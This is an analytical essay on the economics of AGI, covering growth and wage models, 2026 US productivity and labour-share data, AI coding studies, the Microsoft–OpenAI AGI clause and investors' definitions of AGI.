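The same limit applies to a whole economy if machines can do half of the work and the two halves must be done in fixed proportion. It is higher if people can use more of the automated work to make up for having less of the rest, for example if a careful design makes the fitting quicker. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a formula for the limit, in which a is the fraction of tasks that machines can do and σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily one task can make up for another:

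highest possible output = (1 − a)^(1 / (σ − 1)) times the output without automation

| Tasks that machines can do | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Reaching these limits would take an almost unlimited supply of machines. Wages would rise as much as output, because the work that only people can do would be the scarce part of production. The opposite happened in the Cobb-Douglas example, where people had no such work.

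Cunningham replies that if such bottlenecks exist, AGI hasn't arrived. That follows from his definition, but METR's and Google DeepMind's definitions don't require physical work. AI could therefore count as AGI under them while people still had to build houses and look after the sick.

People may also choose to keep some work for themselves. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs, such as priest and judge, that society might reserve for people even after machines can do them. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing. Cunningham thinks a preference for human services would affect who gets the income but wouldn't stop the output of everything else from doubling. He also doubts the preference is strong, since people already buy recorded music and factory-made furniture.

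### When computing power sets the wage

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines an economy with AGI in which *compute*, the total computing power available, keeps growing. AGI here means that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, though it may be too expensive to be worth using. Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount or value of that work also grows without limit. Energy and food production are likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is *supplementary*, meaning people value it but the economy can grow without more of it.

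Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. Otherwise the limited number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and workers are alike, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + cH)

- Q is the amount of compute.
- H is the number of workers.
- c is the compute needed to replace one worker.
- A is the output from one unit of compute.

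People now add to output in the same way as extra compute would. No firm would pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could do the job, so the wage is A × c, where A is the output from one unit of compute and c is the compute needed to replace one worker. The labour share is cH / (Q + cH), where Q is the economy's total compute and cH is the compute needed to replace all workers. If these two amounts are equal, workers get half of all income. If Q is 99 times cH, output is 50 times higher than when they are equal, but the wage is the same and workers get 1 percent of income. As compute keeps growing, output grows at the same rate and the labour share tends to zero.

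People may keep supplementary jobs, but firms would automate those too if the pay rose above the cost of replacing the workers with compute. Comparative advantage, the principle that each side gains by concentrating on what it does relatively well, can therefore keep people in work even as their share of income falls.

It could take a long time for compute to dwarf human labour. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Cunningham bases his 100 million AGIs on the number of AI chips expected in 2030, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. By the estimates Restrepo cites, those chips would match 100,000 to 10 million brains. But brains may be a poor guide to how much compute it takes to replace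 workers, since a calculator does arithmetic with far less computation than a brain.

### Do wages collapse?

Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they wouldn't accept less in total. Individual workers could still lose, especially if a software advance suddenly made it cheap to automate the last task that only they could do. Restrepo also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production needs land too, workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Wages fell in the Cobb-Douglas example because fixed capital was another scarce resource, which Restrepo's assumption rules out.

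In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, wages collapse. Capital, in the form of machines, can do any task up to a limit of complexity that rises over time. At first automation raises wages, because it raises productivity while people are still scarce. But eventually so few tasks are left that only people can do that some people have to compete directly with machines, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. If the economy has ten units of capital per worker, this point comes when machines can do 10/11, or 91 percent, of the tasks. In one such example, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of the tasks and then fall by about 85 percent. Rising wages early in the process are therefore weak evidence that workers will do well later.

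Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, allowing capital to grow as people save and invest.

| Scenario | Automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages rise |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20; output growth reaches 18% |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
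| A burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Under their parameters, the "collapse" is a fall to about 36 percent of the starting wage. The 18 percent growth rate depends heavily on the assumption that, after full automation, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. If it produced 0.3 units and nothing else changed, growth would be 8 percent, too low to pass Nadella's test.

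The two results on wages conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different economies. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute or other capital. Korinek and Suh's workers already use capital, whose annual return (before wear and tear) rises from 14 to 50 percent with full automation. At that higher return, workers who left for a zone without AI could no longer afford the same equipment. Korinek and Suh's comparison is more relevant to today's workers, who also depend on buildings and machinery, so Restrepo's result doesn't guarantee that wages would stay at or above their current level.

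Automating research could raise wages again, because better technology makes each worker more productive. Growth remains steady in Restrepo's model, which assumes that compute grows at a constant rate regardless of output. In Korinek and Suh's model, people can reinvest the extra output in more machines, and growth accelerates until output becomes infinite in finite time. They expect scarce resources to prevent this in reality. Scarcity could also hurt workers. If minerals account for a tenth of the value of production, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

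### What counts as output decoupling

*Output decoupling* means that output grows without matching growth in human hours worked or pay, by more than ordinary productivity growth explains. Economists can look for it in three measures:

- **Hours:** output grows faster than the number of hours people work.
- **Pay:** output per hour grows faster than hourly pay after inflation.
- **Labour share:** workers receive a falling fraction of national income.

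The labour share equals hourly pay divided by output per hour, so it falls when pay grows more slowly than output per hour. If output per hour grows by 3 percent a year and hourly pay by 1 percent, a labour share of 60 percent falls to 49 percent in ten years. Published figures can differ from this calculation because statisticians often adjust pay for inflation using consumer prices but adjust output using a broader set of prices.

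Output normally grows faster than hours worked, because better tools and methods let people produce more per hour. If output per hour grows by 2 percent a year, output doubles in 35 years with no increase in hours. Economists therefore have to subtract the normal rate of productivity growth to find anything unusual. If output grows by 3 percent, hours by 0.5 percent and productivity normally by 1.5 percent, only 1 percentage point is left to explain. Even that may have nothing to do with AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that firms often keep more staff than they need during a downturn and cut the excess hours later, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

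| | Output per human hour | Hourly pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 67% |
| Ordinary growth, after 35 years at 2% | 200 | 200 | 67% |
| M = 9H, same capital | 464 | 46 | 6.7% |
| M = 9H, 10 times the capital | 1,000 | 100 | 6.7% |

The labour share is the best of the three measures for distinguishing replacement from ordinary growth, but it isn't conclusive. It can fall without replacement, for example when income from housing rises. It can also stay high while machines take over a lot of work, if people still do the bottleneck tasks.

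### Nordhaus's tests for accelerating growth

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed a broader set of tests. An *economic singularity* in this sense is a period of rapid, accelerating growth driven by automation. As Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains, signs of its approach would include:

- firms being able to substitute capital for labour easily;
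- accelerating productivity growth;
- a rising share of income going to capital;
- capital growing faster than output, at an increasing rate;
- information technology making up more of the capital stock.

Nordhaus also checked whether official statistics might be missing productivity gains from information technology. If they were, the gains should appear in the industries that use the technology.

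In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If it is below 1, even very productive computers account for a shrinking share of production, and growth slows towards the growth rate of labour. If it is above 1, capital's share keeps rising and growth accelerates. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and made capital 10 percent more productive each year. Growth rose sharply only after about 70 years. Because people and machines were still imperfect substitutes, wages then rose rapidly too, even as workers' share of income fell towards zero.

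Nordhaus, using data that ended in the mid-2010s, found that productivity growth was slowing and the evidence on substitution was ambiguous. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would not reach 80 percent until around 2100. In his simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share reached that level.

These results predate modern language models, so they provide little evidence on whether AI has since changed the trend. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, also objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of short-term data. Korinek and Suh's results strengthen that objection, since wages and capital's share can change suddenly once machines can do enough of the work. In their example, extrapolating the wage trend from the first 80 percent of automation would have predicted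 further rises just before wages collapsed.

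## Has output begun to grow without labour?

By late 2026, AI had clearly increased the amount of code programmers write, but the effect shrinks at each later step towards finished products and sales. Official US figures show output growing with almost no increase in hours, and workers' share of income at a record low. But they also show low unemployment and productivity growth close to its long-run average, which is hard to reconcile with machines replacing workers on a large scale.

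### From code to customers

Programmers adopted AI early, and their tools record much of what they do, so software is a good place to look for the first effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company counted *pull requests*, batches of code changes submitted for review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

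The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may explain part of the increase, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. By their preferred estimate, AI multiplied output by 1.46. The gain was about 12 percent at first and grew with use, though this may be partly because productive developers use AI more.

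The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues still consider their result an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, but the 12 percent gain in older ones wasn't statistically significant.

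This company's output grew along with the number of people producing it. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number per developer doubled, which implies that about one and a half times as many people were contributing code. Each reviewer had roughly twice as many pull requests to check, and the company coped by having AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Programmers didn't reverse a larger share of the changes, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the code would be harder to maintain. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, or from under $2 to about $19 per pull request.

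In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The first three rows below show the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone. The last row comes from separate data on four app stores.

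| Stage | Change |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | +180% |
| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | +30% |
| Total use of new apps in their first three months | No increase |

The gains shrink because the human work at each stage, such as reviewing the code and deciding what to release, is a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. For illustration, suppose that a stage combines code and review with equal weights, and that both start at 1:

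output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code rises by 180 percent, to 2.8, and review stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent.

The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but a growing share of them get almost no users. MIT Sloan likewise reports no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which could be valuable.

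The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to output. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the US but had raised code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Programmers would probably have written much of that code themselves without AI.

### What firms report

Most American firms don't use AI. The share using it rose from 18 to 22 percent over the eight months to mid-2026, according to the Census Bureau's regular survey. Older figures aren't comparable, because the bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about any business function. The survey also counts a firm that occasionally uses AI to write an advertisement the same as one that has automated its whole accounts department.

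Large firms are further ahead with AI agents. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The agents may still be useful, since competition can pass the benefit on to customers. If every law firm halves the cost of a contract, clients will probably pay less and the firms may earn no more than before.

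Revenue per employee is a popular measure because it needs only two numbers, which most listed companies publish. A company with $100 million in revenue and 500 employees, for example, would have revenue of $200,000 per employee. But this figure can rise for reasons unrelated to replacing labour.

| What the company does | Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has AI take over 100 jobs | $100 million | 400 | $250,000 |
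| Moves 100 jobs to a contractor | $100 million | 400 | $250,000 |
| Builds a data centre and rents it out | $130 million | 520 | $250,000 |
| Sells its consulting business | $80 million | 320 | $250,000 |

AI replaces labour only in the first row. In the second, the same work takes just as many people, but another company employs them. In the third, the company has added expensive capital, and revenue per employee doesn't account for its cost. In the fourth, the sales mix has changed, and the consultants are still working, but for the new owner. A better measure would subtract what the company buys from other firms from its revenue and divide the result by all hours worked, including contractors' hours, but outsiders can rarely get those figures.

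### The gap for young workers

The best-known evidence of lost jobs concerns people starting their careers. Stanford's "Canaries" study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses ADP payroll records to compare employment by age and by exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work AI could do. In the August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.

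A gap like this can open without anyone losing a job, if firms hire fewer beginners. It can also have causes other than AI. People can do most of the exposed jobs from home, and firms may find it harder to train beginners remotely or may hire abroad instead. The original 2025 study found that remote work didn't fully explain the pattern, which makes AI a plausible cause of at least part of the gap. But the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and a shift in hiring from younger to older workers wouldn't by itself reduce the total labour in the economy.

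### The national figures

The main US figures cover the nonfarm business sector, which accounts for about 76 percent of GDP and excludes government, nonprofits, households and farms. The table compares the latest figures for the three forms of decoupling with earlier ones. The figures come from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which reports the official November release, and from the September release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

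| Form | Latest figures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Output +3.7%, hours +0.1% (third quarter of 2026, annual rates) | Output +2.5%, hours +0.4% a year from late 2019 to mid-2026 |
| Pay | Output per hour +2.1%, hourly pay after inflation +1.0% (over the past year) | +2.2% and +1.7% in 2025 (including farms) |
| Labour share | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) | Lowest since the series began in 1947 |

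The pattern in the first row isn't new, though it looks like output growing without labour. In 2024, business output grew by 3 percent with no increase in hours worked. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 2.1 percent since 1947. It is now almost 5 percent higher than it would have been at the 2007 to 2019 rate, but less than 1 percent higher than it would have been at the rate since 1947.

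The recent, lower rate seems the more natural comparison, but AI can't explain all of the improvement. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the start of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT launched, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, point to an acceleration that began after 2017 and attribute about half of it to making and using software.

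Single quarters are weak evidence because they vary widely and statisticians often revise them. In 2025, quarterly productivity growth in the business sector ranged from −1.0 to 5.2 percent at annual rates. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours for six quarters, which raised productivity without any change in output. The latest quarter may also look stronger after revision. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent after the productivity release. If the whole revision applies to nonfarm business and hours don't change, productivity growth would rise from 3.6 to about 4.8 percent for the quarter, and from 2.1 to about 2.4 percent over the year.

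### Why hours are flat

If machines were replacing workers faster than they could find other jobs, unemployment should be rising. It fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in the year to November, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but Infokava's *Ринок праці США несподівано просів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives an average gain of about 71,000 a month in 2026, compared with about 10,000 in 2025. Job growth has picked up while AI has improved quickly.

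Unemployment is an imperfect test because it also falls when people stop looking for work. The labour force shrank by almost 180,000 in November, which accounts for that month's fall in the unemployment rate. A shortage of workers would itself hold down hours worked, and economists would then see output growing without labour for reasons that have little to do with AI.

Some details are consistent with AI reducing demand for certain workers. About 28 percent of unemployed people have been out of work for at least 27 weeks, which the research arm of the job site Indeed considers the highest share outside a recession since 1950. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* notes that finance has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, and much of its work is the kind that AI can do. But high interest rates could also reduce hiring in finance, and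 neither figure measures how much work AI has taken over.

### Why the labour share is falling

A broader measure of the labour share is also unusually low. Pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since 1929, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal analysis. This measure covers the whole economy but only employees' pay, whereas the 53.0 percent figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their labour. (September's release had put the second quarter at 52.8 percent, so 53.0 can be a record low only if statisticians have since raised that figure.)

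The labour share is usually the best sign of replacement, but inflation explains most of its latest fall. The labour share falls when hourly pay, before adjustment for inflation, grows more slowly than output per hour and prices combined. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in the business sector rose by 3.5 percent, output per hour by 2.1 percent and the price of output by 4.7 percent. The labour share therefore fell by about 3.2 percent, or 1.7 percentage points. If prices had risen by 2.4 percent, as they did in 2025, and pay and output per hour had grown at the same rates, it would have fallen by about 1 percent. Firms raised prices much faster than pay, and profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8 percent over the same year.

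AI could still have contributed to the decline in the labour share, because the investment boom has brought large technology companies exceptional profits. But a company that makes large profits selling AI chips can lower the national labour share even if none of its customers has replaced a worker. The decline also began long before language models. Common Dreams puts the labour share at about 58 percent in 1970 and says the fall accelerated in the 2000s, alongside globalisation and declining union membership.

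Bontadini and colleagues compare income across industries to separate selling AI from replacing workers with it. The share of income earned by software and related research has risen sharply since 2017 in the industries that produce software, but only modestly elsewhere. That is evidence against widespread replacement, though the data end in 2024. The comparison can also miss replacement by rented AI. When a hospital rents AI through the cloud, the accounts record an ordinary expense for the hospital and capital income for the cloud company. Counting cloud payments as capital income for the industries that make them partly corrects for this, but those payments also cover data storage and other services that aren't AI.

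They also estimate how easily capital replaced labour in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019. All their estimates of the elasticity of substitution are below 1, so cheaper capital would tend to raise labour's share of income. This is a reason not to assume that cheap AI must impoverish workers, but the estimates cover machines and software that could do far fewer kinds of work than AGI would.

### What the accounts may miss

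SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* argues that much of what AI produces never appears in GDP. It distinguishes work that people used to do for pay from work that nobody did before AI made it cheap, such as summarising six months of emails before a meeting. In its example of the first kind, a lawyer charges $150 for a simple will and an AI system does the job for $0.50, so the national accounts record a large fall in spending on legal services. They should record a lower price for the same number of wills, but statisticians have no standard unit of legal work to count.

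This is a real problem for services that households buy. SemiAnalysis extends it to business services with an example that doesn't work. A company that paid $10,000 for human-resources services starts doing the same work in-house with $10 of AI, and GDP supposedly falls by $9,990. But GDP counts only final products and subtracts what firms buy from one another. If the company sells $100,000 of goods to consumers and has no other suppliers, it and its supplier together add $100,000 to GDP in both cases.

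| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Company's contribution to GDP | $90,000 | $99,990 |
| Supplier's contribution to GDP | $10,000 | $10 |
| **Total** | **$100,000** | **$100,000** |

GDP is unchanged, and the money that used to pay the supplier's staff has become the company's profit. The statistics still count the output, and the replacement of labour would appear as a fall in labour's share of income. If the company passed the saving on to consumers, the price statistics would record lower prices for its goods.

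Missing output also has to grow as a share of the economy to distort the growth rate much. SemiAnalysis itself mentions that a 2013 change in the national accounts, which added research and other intellectual property, raised total US output in the 1990s by about $3.6 trillion but barely changed its growth rate. Statisticians who miss 5 percent of output every year still measure growth correctly, but if the missing share rises from zero to 5 percent in two years, they understate growth by about 2.5 percentage points a year.

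Another possible error is in the price of AI. Bontadini and colleagues collected the launch prices of 21 leading models, charged per *token* (a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of a word). The price of a million tokens fell from $45 in March 2023 to $21 in March 2026, with an estimated trend of −24.5 percent a year. A token from a 2026 model is worth more because the model is better, so they divide each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gives a trend of −38.5 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −56 to −14 percent. They report that the adjusted price fell to about $8.

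Adjusting for quality is right in principle, but these numbers don't fit the method. A fall to $8 would require the index score to rise about 2.6-fold, but the best public score rose by only a third, from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Dividing by this index is also arbitrary, because its zero point has no meaning. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the gaps between models wouldn't change, but the same progress would count as a 2.6-fold rise.

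Even a large error in AI prices would have had little effect on measured GDP in 2025. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI software and cloud services that year at $72 billion. If all of it came from final sales in the US and official statistics missed a 38.5 percent fall in price, they would understate real output by about $45 billion, or 0.15 percent of a $30 trillion economy. The true error would be smaller because firms buy much of this AI as an input, and statisticians subtract inputs when they calculate GDP. The possible error grows with AI revenue.

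### Can anyone refute a claim about invisible output?

No GDP figure can refute the claim that AI is transforming the economy if strong growth counts as evidence for it and weak growth counts as evidence that AI's output is dark. SemiAnalysis partly avoids this problem by naming "fingerprints" that dark output should leave. One is that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI falls while average pay there rises, because the junior, lowest-paid jobs disappear first. SemiAnalysis reports seeing this pattern, but an ordinary hiring freeze would also produce it. The firm also has an interest in finding the pattern, since it sells the monitor that tracks such signs.

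Hours worked are a better test, because replacing paid work frees people's time even if nobody can value what the AI produces. SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could help with or take over tasks that cost $1.5 trillion in labour, roughly a tenth of all US pay. It doesn't claim that this labour has disappeared, and it finds more evidence of AI helping workers than replacing them. If firms had replaced all of this labour and the workers had found no other work, total hours would have fallen by about a tenth, but they have risen slightly. If the workers had found other jobs, their new work should have raised measured output well above its usual trend, unless what they produced was not measured either.

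Work that nobody did before is harder to test because it frees no hours. When a firm does it, the benefit should eventually appear as higher sales or lower costs, unless the benefit is better quality that statisticians also miss, such as sounder legal advice. Households may do such work without any transaction to record. Researchers could still estimate its value by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month.

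Anyone who believes that most of AI's output is dark can't use GDP to show that output is growing without labour. They would do better to track hours worked in the occupations most exposed to AI, and to say in advance how far those hours would have to fall, and by when, for the claim to hold.

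## Do investors and firms need a definition of AGI?

A company deciding whether to buy an AI service can mostly ignore the question of what counts as AGI and track hours worked, wages and sales, which are easier to observe than general intelligence. Some investors argue that they can do the same. But people who build data centres or lend money for 30 years have to decide long before AI shows up in employment figures. And for years, one of the industry's most important contracts, between Microsoft and OpenAI, had terms that depended on AGI.

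### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) planned to raise more money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It described AGI as a system that could master a field to world-expert level, and master more fields than any one person, as if it combined "Curie, Turing, and Bach". Its 2018 Charter instead defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. A system that ran every call centre and tax office might satisfy the Charter's definition without making discoveries or composing music.

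OpenAI and Microsoft didn't publish the contract. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the main passage of that report. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum returns its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, citing the same report, adds that the systems had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

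The profit test makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of intelligence. A narrow system that chose advertisements could earn $100 billion, while a general one might earn little if rivals sold something similar. OpenAI had capped its first backers' profits at 100 times their investment, according to Fortune (2019). With the profit test, OpenAI couldn't use AGI as grounds to cut Microsoft off until its systems were capable of earning enough to pay the early investors in full. The word "ability" still left room for a dispute. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, but it could have claimed that its systems were capable of earning far more than they had.

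In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that its access to OpenAI's technology and the companies' revenue sharing would continue through 2030. In October, the companies signed a new agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, as Microsoft (2025) explained in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft didn't name the panel's members or give the definition they would use. The companies replaced these terms in April 2026.

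| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
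| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other companies' software | Until AGI | Ended |

Microsoft (2026) describes the April terms without mentioning AGI. The payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports this as fact. The inference is strong for the payments, because the panel's verdict would have ended them. It is weaker for the research methods, because neither company has said publicly whether the panel still has a role there.

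A lot of money depended on that verdict. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, a verdict two years earlier would have saved it $20 billion. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* puts the new cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue. An accountant can check whether payments have reached the cap without having to define AGI.

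The Decoder, again citing The Information, reports that the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. They may have dropped the clause because it was convenient, rather than because they couldn't define AGI. Still, the change shows that a date and a sum of money can replace AGI in a contract, even one between companies that expect AGI to be built.

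### Two definitions from business

*2026*, an essay from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". This takes knowledge, reasoning, and the ability to keep trying until something works. In the essay's main example, a company founder asks an AI agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent searches job profiles, finds that titles reveal little, looks at conference talks instead, and drops candidates who have just changed jobs. After 31 minutes it recommends one person and drafts an email to her.

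The example doesn't show whether she took the job, whether a human recruiter would have found someone better, or how many of the agent's next 100 searches went as well, all of which an investor would want to know. Sequoia Capital admits that agents still fail and sometimes confidently pursue the wrong course. Its "litmus test", whether you can hire an agent, is easier to check. An investor could count the customers who pay for an agent in place of an employee, then see how many renew and how much help the agent needs. But an agent can pass this test without being general. Most of the products Sequoia Capital lists do one kind of work, such as recruiting or testing computer security.

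Another Sequoia Capital essay, *AI in 2026*, instead predicts that AGI will arrive in the 2030s at the earliest. Yet both essays are optimistic about start-ups that sell AI to businesses, so an investor could believe either one and back the same companies.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). But a company that sells 1 percent of its shares for $10 million is worth $1 billion on paper, even if it has no customers. If investors pay that much because they believe AGI has arrived, the resulting valuation would count as evidence that they are right. Revenue or profit would be a better standard.

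An investor would also need to know how much people helped and how many attempts failed. If 10,000 agents each started a company and one became valuable, luck might be a better explanation than ability. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the claim remains hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds such a business. Huang didn't mention the $1 billion company when he declared in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

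### The argument for ignoring the label

The argument that investors and firms can do without a definition has three premises:

1. An investment is worth the cash it will bring in, and AI adds to this by doing work that people would otherwise have been paid for or by increasing what a firm can sell.
2. Firms and investors can observe both of these effects.
3. Calling a system AGI changes neither of them.

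They should therefore track the labour replaced and the output added, and leave the definition to others.

Different people have made parts of this argument. Harry Stebbings, who hosts the venture-capital podcast 20VC, makes the narrowest version, which is about labour alone. In Beck's summary in *The Pinhole View of AI Value*, a company stops paying $1 million in salaries and pays $100,000 for an AI service. Sequoia Capital asks "so what?" about any new technical ability and answers by looking at its real-world impact. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the debate over what counts as AGI a "distraction" and the exact point at which machines equal people "economically and philosophically moot". But they don't recommend watching labour instead, because they think the important limit is how much of AI's work people can check.

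The premise about the label is the strongest of the three. If an AI system lets an insurer process the same claims with 30 percent fewer hours of work, the insurer saves the same amount whether or not anyone calls the system AGI. The label does matter in contracts that mention AGI, like Microsoft's, and when other people spend money because they believe AGI is coming.

### Savings are not the only value, or always the firm's to keep

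Kent Beck, a software engineer, compares Stebbings's argument to saying that a car is valuable only because you don't have to pay for a horse. A firm can also gain from AI by selling more, earning the same revenue sooner, paying the same costs later, or having more options in future. For example, if AI lets ten support workers do the work that used to take 25, a firm with ten can keep them all and serve two and a half times as many customers.

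These gains differ greatly in size. At an interest rate of 10 percent, receiving $1 million a month earlier is worth only about $8,000. One of Beck's examples of a delayed cost is a labour saving, since a firm that hires two people six months later than planned saves six months of their salaries. Additional sales can be worth much more, but the argument above already includes them. Beck's objection therefore refutes the version about labour alone, but mostly doesn't affect the broader one. Future options are the exception, because a firm that could now enter a foreign market but hasn't done so has gained something that doesn't appear in its payroll or sales figures.

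Competition is a bigger problem. In the hypothetical example below, a firm replaces $1 million of labour with a $100,000 AI service, and then its rivals do the same and cut their prices.

| | Before AI | Only this firm uses AI | Its rivals use AI too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $1.1 million |
| Wages for this work | $1.0 million | $0 | $0 |
| AI service | $0 | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
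| Other costs | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| **Profit** | **$0.2 million** | **$1.1 million** | **$0.2 million** |

The firm replaces the same amount of labour in the last two columns, but in the last one its customers get the whole $900,000. An investor who tracked only labour would expect the firm's profit to stay at $1.1 million. The company selling the AI service may not keep much either if a rival offers one that works equally well. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could make them like Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google or Apple.

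### When checking becomes the limit

Catalini and colleagues divide work into four zones according to the cost of automating a task and the cost of checking the result. The cost of automating falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of checking depends on people's time and falls much more slowly.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
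| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

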